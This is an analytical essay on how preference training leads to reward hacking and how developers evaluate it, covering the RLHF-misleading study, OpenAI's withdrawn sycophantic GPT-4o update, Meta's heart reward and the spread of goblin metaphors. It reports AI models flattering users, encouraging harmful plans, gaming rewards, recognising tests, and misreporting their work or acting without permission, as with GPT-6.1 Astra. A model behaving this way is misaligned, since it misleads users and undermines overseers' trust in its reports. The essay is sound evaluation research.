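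The most serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases this was not enough to determine the answer. Such a policy can learn to argue better but has little opportunity to become more accurate.

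Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and truncated the policy's copy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full passage therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

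They also say that the reward hacking had already disappeared in that last run, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But the original claim was that approval can rise without any gain in correctness, and a run with rising reward and flat accuracy could still fit that claim. Only human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues responded that the missing information was part of the design, since people with limited time cannot check long sources either. That describes a hurried rater reasonably well, but their paper presents the setup as standard practice and does not mention that the reward models never saw the passages. The programming task has a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.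 Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

The human results still show that approval can rise while correctness stays flat, because evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the full passage. But these results are poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training has this effect. The corrected run suggests that much of the improvement may be real when a policy can earn reward for correct answers.

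Counting how often the question-answering model chose each letter would have revealed that something was wrong. This simple check needs neither evaluators nor an answer key. The model chose answer B 88.5% of the time before PPO began, and in the replications of the original setup it gave the same letter about 98% of the time after training.

### What a held-out check has to satisfy

The experiments so far suggest four conditions for a check that can reveal a bad run:

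1. The developer has not optimised the model against it, either in training or by choosing among versions.
2. It does not make the same mistakes as the proxy reward.
3. It covers the behaviour in question.
4. The developer applies it to the trained policy's own outputs, and it is still accurate on them.

| Condition | Human ratings | Answer key | Model judge | Gold reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
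| Not optimised | Doubtful if similar ratings trained the proxy | Met if the questions stay out of training and tuning | Met if the judge did not label the training data | Met until its scores enter training or selection |
| Different mistakes | Often fails, since the proxy learned from people | Usually met, since style cannot change the key | Uncertain | Uncertain, especially with similar training data |
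| Covers the behaviour | Broad, but misses what raters cannot verify | Only questions with a definite answer | Depends on the instructions and on what the judge can verify | Mostly overall quality |
| Accurate on the trained policy's outputs | Can get worse, as in the experiments above | Yes | Needs testing | Needs testing |

The second condition is usually the hardest for human ratings to meet, because a reward model trained on hurried judgements learns the raters' mistakes. This probably happened with the copied summaries in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The same risk applies when a company tests a new version of a model on its users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update described in the next section.

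Answer keys are the best check for shared mistakes, but they have the narrowest coverage. A model that always guesses gets about half of two-choice questions right, and the key marks those guesses as correct. A key also cannot detect quotations invented to support a correct answer, so a developer who wants to know whether a model fabricates evidence has to check the evidence separately.

Telling a judge the facts can combine the reliability of an answer key with the flexibility of a judge. When Wang and colleagues tested whether policies invented details about nonexistent laws and novels, they told the judge that the law or novel did not exist. The judge then only had to recognise whether the response presented invented details as fact. A manual check of 50 labels from this test and the sycophancy test found one borderline error.

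Checks that look inside the model may also catch a planted fault but miss one that training produces by itself. Earlier work had tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe scored almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%). Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the model trained with PPO, and it did little better than guessing, even after they searched for better settings.

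### What agreement between judges shows

Developers often support a gold reward by showing that other judges agree with it. The gold reward in the rent-seeking experiments averaged two reward models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 calibration pairs. Two Gemma judges from outside the policies' model families agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but on many others it switched its choice when the order of the responses was reversed. Counting each of those as half an agreement lowers its agreement to about 79%.

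How much this shows about accuracy depends on whether the judges' mistakes are independent. If two judges are each right with probability a and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 91.4% then means each is right about 95.5% of the time. But the same agreement rate is possible with an average accuracy of only 70%, if both are right on 65.7% of pairs, both are wrong on 25.7%, and they disagree on the other 8.6%.

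The two gold models may well make the same mistakes. Both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and differ mainly in their base models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B), so similar preference data could have given them similar biases.

The outside judges help because they come from other developers, but their mistakes don't look independent either. If the gold reward were right 95.5% of the time and all mistakes were independent, the two Gemma judges' agreement with it would imply accuracies of about 89% and 90%. They would then agree with each other on about 81% of pairs, but they agreed on 89% of a separate set of 294 pairs. Using different pairs may explain some of the difference, and some comparisons can be hard enough that both judges get them wrong. Two models from one family may well share biases too, so a second Gemma judge adds less evidence than its agreement rate suggests.

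Agreement of 85% to 87% is good evidence that the gold reward does not merely reflect a quirk of one model family. But the judges may all overrate the same things, such as confident claims that none of them can verify. The gold reward could also do poorly on rare behaviours, because a type of response that appears in 1% of pairs can change the agreement rate by at most one percentage point.

Most importantly, agreement can change as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues partly tested this with 556 pairs sampled across their training runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the Gemma judges on 85.9% and 88.3% of the pairs it decided, almost the same as on the earlier pairs. This is reassuring about the judges, but not directly about the gold reward, which the comparison did not include.

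Once gold scores enter training, the gold reward and the judges can rank runs differently. Wang and colleagues used gold scores on a random 20% of responses in some runs, and in others only on the roughly 8% that one proxy rated much higher than a second proxy did. The random method gave the higher final gold reward, at 1.90 standard deviations compared with 1.67, but its policies won slightly fewer of the judges' comparisons with the starting policy, at 71.4% compared with 73.1%.

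### Choosing among many versions

A check can become an optimization target even if the developer never trains on its scores. Suppose a developer saves 60 versions of a model, scores them all with one check and releases the version with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the check as the proxy reward. The released version tends to be good, but its score also tends to be too high.

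In an invented example, 20 versions of a model differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. The check adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, and both distributions are normal. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.64 points above average, but the true quality of that version will be only about 1.32 points above average. Picking it is still better than picking at random, which would bring no expected gain, but its score is twice the real improvement.

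Retesting the winner on new prompts removes only part of the exaggeration. Suppose half of the error's variance comes from the particular prompts and half from a lasting bias, such as a preference for long answers. A second test with the same check would then give about 1.98 points, because the bias would remain. A different check with independent errors would give the true 1.32 on average.

In practice, developers can choose a version with one check and confirm the choice with another, as the OLMo 3 developers did with their two tests of long texts. The second check also becomes less reliable if developers return to it after every disappointing result. Choosing among a few dozen versions optimizes against a check much less than hundreds of training steps do, so one choice usually does little damage. The damage can add up over many projects, particularly when every team uses the same judge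 to decide which data, settings and reward models to keep.

### When a model recognises the test

An accurate check on a model's outputs can still mislead if the model behaves differently during testing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

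Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI randomly samples conversations with an earlier model from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next response, and another model grades it for specific kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses showing each kind is a forecast of how often it will occur after release.

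To see how recognisable the tests were, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those from simulated conversations and 5.4% of those from real ones. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that. GPT-5.2 could identify competition mathematics problems as tests almost every time, but it never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning on them. It mentioned one in 26.8% of cases on tests for scheming, compared with 0.007% in the simulation.

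The forecasts can be checked after release, which is unusual for a safety test. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. Those prompts also came from real traffic, so the existing tests probably did worse more because they used difficult cases than because the model recognised a test.

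Predicting how often a behaviour would occur was harder. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they did better on most of the behaviours that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

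Outside evaluators can use public conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

A judge can still be misled when the prompts are real. The simulation uses GPT-5 Thinking to label responses, and its labels for deceptive behaviour often depend on the tested model's written reasoning revealing what it is doing. If the judge accepts convincing falsehoods both before and after release, the forecast will match the later measurement, but both will understate how often the model deceives.

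Old conversations also cannot cover everything a new model might do. Very rare failures can be missing even from a simulation of a million conversations, and a new ability can create failures that no earlier conversation would trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of the model's work from start to finish before restoring limited access.

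## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a much fuller account. It describes the change in training and explains why the model passed each check, but it gives no measurements.

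The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on accounts from more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

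### Adding a reward from users

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. Its teams usually test small changes separately and combine the successful ones into a single update. The GPT-4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

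Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks it probably trained a reward model to predict them, which would have to learn from single responses instead of pairs. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 overoptimization study, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give these ratings always do both, and they have a stake in the answer that a paid rater doesn't, for example when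 they ask about their own business plan.

An invented example shows how a second reward can change which response wins. The numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its rewards or weights. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank response or a flattering one. The primary reward is 1.00 for the frank response and 0.70 for the flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.30 and 0.80. If training adds w times the thumbs reward to the primary reward, the frank response leads by

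0.30 − 0.50w,

so the flattering response wins once w exceeds 0.6.

The table also includes a second, unrelated change that adds 0.20 to the reward of the flattering response. The last column gives the probability of the flattering response at the optimum for β = 0.1, if the two responses start out equally likely.

| Reward used in training | Frank response | Flattering response | Probability of flattery |
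|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% |
| Primary + 0.4 × thumbs | 1.12 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Primary + second change | 1.00 | 0.90 | 27% |
| Primary + 0.4 × thumbs + second change | 1.12 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Primary + 0.8 × thumbs | 1.24 | 1.34 | 73% |

The frank response still wins after either change alone, but loses when both are present. Whichever change comes first increases flattery by 22 percentage points, and the other then adds 46, so testing them separately would underestimate their combined effect. But neither change would have looked harmless to a developer who measured flattery, because either one alone raises it from 5% to 27%.

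Lambert writes that RL with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. That seems too strong, since in the example the weights and the gaps between scores determine the outcome. A reward that is easy to raise could still dominate early in a real run.

Before training, OpenAI could have made a rough forecast of whether the combined rewards were likely to raise or lower sycophancy, at least initially. It could have scored a few thousand responses from the existing GPT-4o for sycophancy and for each proposed reward, then calculated the covariance of sycophancy with each reward. The weighted sum of these covariances is the covariance of sycophancy with the weighted sum of the rewards. The forecast would not have covered changes to memory or training data, which are not rewards. OpenAI does not mention such a forecast in either of its accounts.

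### A similar reward at Meta

Meta has published an experiment that used a reward based on feedback from its own chatbot's users, including the weight given to each reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart, which happens for about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, changing only the weight on hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the rewards traded off against each other across the whole model rather than being added together for each response, as in the example.

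| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts in an A/B test | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares how the groups respond. In this test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, but the share of responses with "bye" also nearly tripled at the lower weight. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

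This was clearly foreseeable from the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. HH, by contrast, was too prone to keeping the conversation going, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding user approval will always encourage the same behaviour, and needs to look at which responses people approve of.

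Approval was easy to forecast: across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using this score to block releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. On their own, the score and the A/B test would both have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye.

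### Why the update passed each check

OpenAI's offline evaluations used fixed datasets to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI later concluded that its offline tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch it. A model can improve at coding while becoming more flattering about people's personal plans, and a coding test would not detect the flattery.

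OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations mainly tested for harm by malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI gives no results for this update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the candidates chosen for A/B testing were among the highest scorers on intelligence and safety. Tests built around malicious requests don't represent the people HH mainly put at risk, who wanted advice or reassurance. OpenAI also had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

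Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to over-the-top validation of users and, according to three employees, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the newspaper's sources are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch.

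The last check was an A/B test with a small share of users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users preferred HH's responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so users' approval in the test was only weak evidence of quality. OpenAI had also chosen HH from a handful of candidates because HH did best in this test, so it had selected for approval twice.

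OpenAI initially promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if the measure could distinguish helpful answers from flattering ones. Whether users come back daily is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favoured HH.

The A/B test may have been right about average approval despite the angry reaction after release. Complaints came from the most vocal users, and most people may still have liked the model. Lambert suggests it may have been a better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

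OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good metrics and launched the update because users had responded well. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's account, considers this the biggest mistake. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Lambert points out that slightly odd models are common and that it can be hard to identify what is wrong with them. OpenAI has not said publicly how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how strong a warning the testers' unease was.

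OpenAI could have counted how often HH and GG each flattered users, which would have been better than either trusting or overruling the testers. If flattery had risen from 5% to 10% of responses, a sample of 500 responses from each version would have shown a difference of about three standard errors. Labelling those 1,000 responses would have taken very little work compared with preparing the update.

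### Would a sycophancy test have stopped the launch?

OpenAI had good reasons to run such a test. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not part of the launch process. In March, Altman had asked colleagues to look into emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

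Researchers had also warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings from simulated users over several rounds. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else.

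Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. The experiments with simulated users give reason to doubt that tests would have revealed the problem. On existing benchmarks, including the one from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores without making the model much less harmful.

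HH should have been easier to catch, because its flattery was obvious enough for users to complain right away. Williams and colleagues found that a judge model reading responses to training-like prompts could recognise openly harmful encouragement, although it could miss subtler manipulation. A sycophancy test made from realistic ChatGPT conversations would therefore probably have shown an increase. A benchmark that tests whether the model repeats a user's factual mistakes might have missed it, because a model can praise a bad business idea without getting any facts wrong.

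It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted on the result. Behavioural tests did not normally block launches, and a poor sycophancy score would have been one bad result among many good ones. Comparing HH only with GG would also have made the problem look smaller, because GG was already too sycophantic. Still, a measured increase in sycophancy would have supported the testers' complaint with the kind of evidence OpenAI was relying on, and this seems more likely than not to have at least delayed the release.

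### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

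The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score on conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. The card gives no score for HH, so we can't tell from these figures whether the test would have detected its sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paid users. Measuring sycophancy directly in an A/B test fixes much of what was wrong with the April test.

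OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This addresses the cause more directly than a new system prompt, which OpenAI says has a more limited effect than further training. But it also makes the good test scores less convincing, because a model can learn to get high scores from its grader without becoming less sycophantic. The decline in real conversations is better evidence if OpenAI measured it with a different grader or checked the labels by hand, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the system card whether it did either.

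OpenAI seems to have used the test again for a later, smaller update that made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In the announcement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality". This also kept OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes, but the company published no figures. If OpenAI only compares each version with the one before, several small increases could still add up to a large one.

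In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further test sets, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI later extended this approach to other kinds of misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, as described in the previous section. It is harder to tell from outside whether expert testers now have more influence over launches. The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

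In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because in tests the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission and misreported what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI let poor results on behaviour outweigh a real improvement. The training recipe is unpublished and the faults may have nothing to do with preference training, so the case is evidence only about pre-release checks. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2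 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives its predecessor as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one.

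## Creature words that spread through several models

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This habit was far milder than the trouble caused by the GPT-4o update, which was visible within days. It grew over several releases without lowering any evaluation score. OpenAI published its explanation, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026.

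The habit was mostly a nuisance. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The case matters because the habit appeared under conditions where OpenAI says it had not rewarded it, and returned in a new model after OpenAI had withdrawn the feature it came from.

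### How OpenAI noticed

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The company gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been very rare after the increase.

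GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in creature words in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". A second internal analysis then found that the creature words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. In its system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures dropped.

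But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex, the company's coding tool, they noticed the creature words immediately. Usage data later showed more of them than with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

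Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, said its own traffic showed the rise in creature words across GPT models, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Arena did not instruct the models to avoid creatures. Its report is some outside confirmation of the trend, but everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI.

### The evidence against one reward

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. This concentration doesn't explain the habit, because a prompt for whimsical responses would bring out more goblins even in a model that was never rewarded for mentioning them.

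To examine the rewards, OpenAI then used Codex to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the differences in score. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked this reward out of several, so a chance result is somewhat more likely than that, but the preference is probably real.

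According to the covariance predictor of Wang and colleagues, a preference like this should initially make the words more common. But the audit does not establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. An output that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and may score higher for that reason. Deleting the creature and rescoring the rest, as Wang and colleagues did with headers, would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Creature words would become more common under either explanation, but the fix may differ, because a reward for whimsy in general could make some other stock joke more common after the creature words were removed.

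OpenAI also does not say what kind of reward it was. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, a detail that is not in OpenAI's account. The blogger andreea points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the reward could equally have come from a judge model or a style classifier.

### Transfer to other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over training, with and without it, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It inferred that the behavior had spread from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

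Training would produce this pattern if it added the same amount to a word's logit under every prompt, because that multiplies the word's odds by the same factor everywhere. For a rare word, this is almost the same as multiplying its probability. For example, if a word appeared in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.025% of others, tripling its odds would raise these rates to about 6% and 0.075%. Both rates would roughly triple, but the absolute increase would be about 75 times larger with the Nerdy prompt.

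The changes users saw were much less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reads OpenAI's chart of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 as a rise of 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly, with a fall for Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two released models, while the training figures follow one model during training. Still, the near-equal rise in training poorly describes how the habit spread in the product.

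OpenAI also reports no training run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would test transfer directly, because another part of the same training could have made the word more common under all prompts at once. OpenAI is suitably cautious in saying that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

Later research makes transfer plausible but shows that it depends on the prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach the small open models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four habits under 15 system prompts. (This is not the group that forecast runs from their training logs.) One of the habits was mentioning goblins. They then measured how much more common each habit was under its training prompt than under the others.

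When they taught the goblin habit under a playful-mentor prompt much like OpenAI's, it stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between goblin mentions with that prompt and with others. When they taught it under "You are a helpful assistant", it spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with the training prompt and 39.4% with others, and Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

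Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves with no system prompt. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's internal activations under each prompt and measured the distance from the average under the default. Habits taught under more distant prompts stayed more confined, and the correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. A developer can compute this distance before training, but Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for ranking prompts, not for estimating how far a habit will spread.

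Earlier training also matters. When the models had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, further goblin training under other prompts left an average gap of only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 otherwise. Part of this difference could be left over from the first round of training. But goblin training also cut the gap for sycophancy taught afterwards from 20.7 to 7.4 points, which a leftover goblin habit cannot explain. If OpenAI's models work similarly, a slight goblin habit in ordinary conversation could have made later personality training leak more. This is still a guess, because the models tested were small and learned from examples, not from a reward.

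### Reused outputs

The tic lasted through several models, which transfer within one run does not explain. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic. The tic then appears more often in the outputs the model generates during training. OpenAI uses some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

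How fast a word spreads through such a loop depends on how much of the data is reused. In an invented example, a word appears in 0.02% of human-written text, and RL triples its rate in each generation of models. Half of the fine-tuning examples for each new generation come from the previous model and half from people, and the fine-tuned model uses the word as often as those examples do.

| Generation | Rate after fine-tuning | Rate after RL | Rate after RL with no reused outputs |
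|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020% | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 2 | 0.040% | 0.120% | 0.060% |
| 3 | 0.070% | 0.210% | 0.060% |
| 4 | 0.115% | 0.345% | 0.060% |

Without reuse, the rate never passes 0.060%. With reuse, it keeps growing because each generation triples the rate and dilution only halves it. The rate would level off if less than a third of the examples came from the previous model. If the reward were removed before the fourth generation, that model would still use the word at 0.115%, nearly six times the human rate, because its training examples already overuse the word. Ending the overuse at once would also require filtering the word out of those examples.

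This fits the two repairs OpenAI made for later training, removing the reward and filtering out data with creature words. The evidence for the loop is weaker. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but it doesn't say how many, or what share its own models had written. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was still trained with the Nerdy reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the relapse came from reused data.

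OpenAI gives no measurements from after the repairs either. The instruction in Codex only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature words back.

### Known and unknown failures

Once somebody suspected the word "goblin", the test was easy. OpenAI already had the outputs and their scores, and only had to compare the scores of outputs with and without the word. It could have done this before releasing GPT-5.1, but nobody had a reason to test for that word, and a goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong or unsafe.

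Once developers have described a failure, such as flattery or an invented link, they can measure how often it occurs and compare that rate with a limit, but only if they use suitable prompts. For *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blogger spent about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, with ten samples per prompt. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two mentions in 50 responses, both from older models. The blogger took this as evidence against a cause in preference training, and OpenAI published its explanation soon afterwards. A direct question about creatures is a poor test for stray metaphors, and if a habit appears in 1% of responses, a set of ten will contain no examples about 90% of the time.

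Searching for an unknown failure means comparing the models in every way possible and examining the largest differences. The crudest method is to give the old and new models the same prompts and compare how often each uses every word. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one response in 10,000 before GPT-5.1 and then rose by 175%. With 100,000 responses from each model, the expected counts are 10 and 27.5, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. Roughly 200 of 50,000 words would differ by that much by chance. With a million responses from each model, the difference is nine standard errors, and the word would stand out clearly. A search of this size is easy using a released product's records, but it would be expensive before release.

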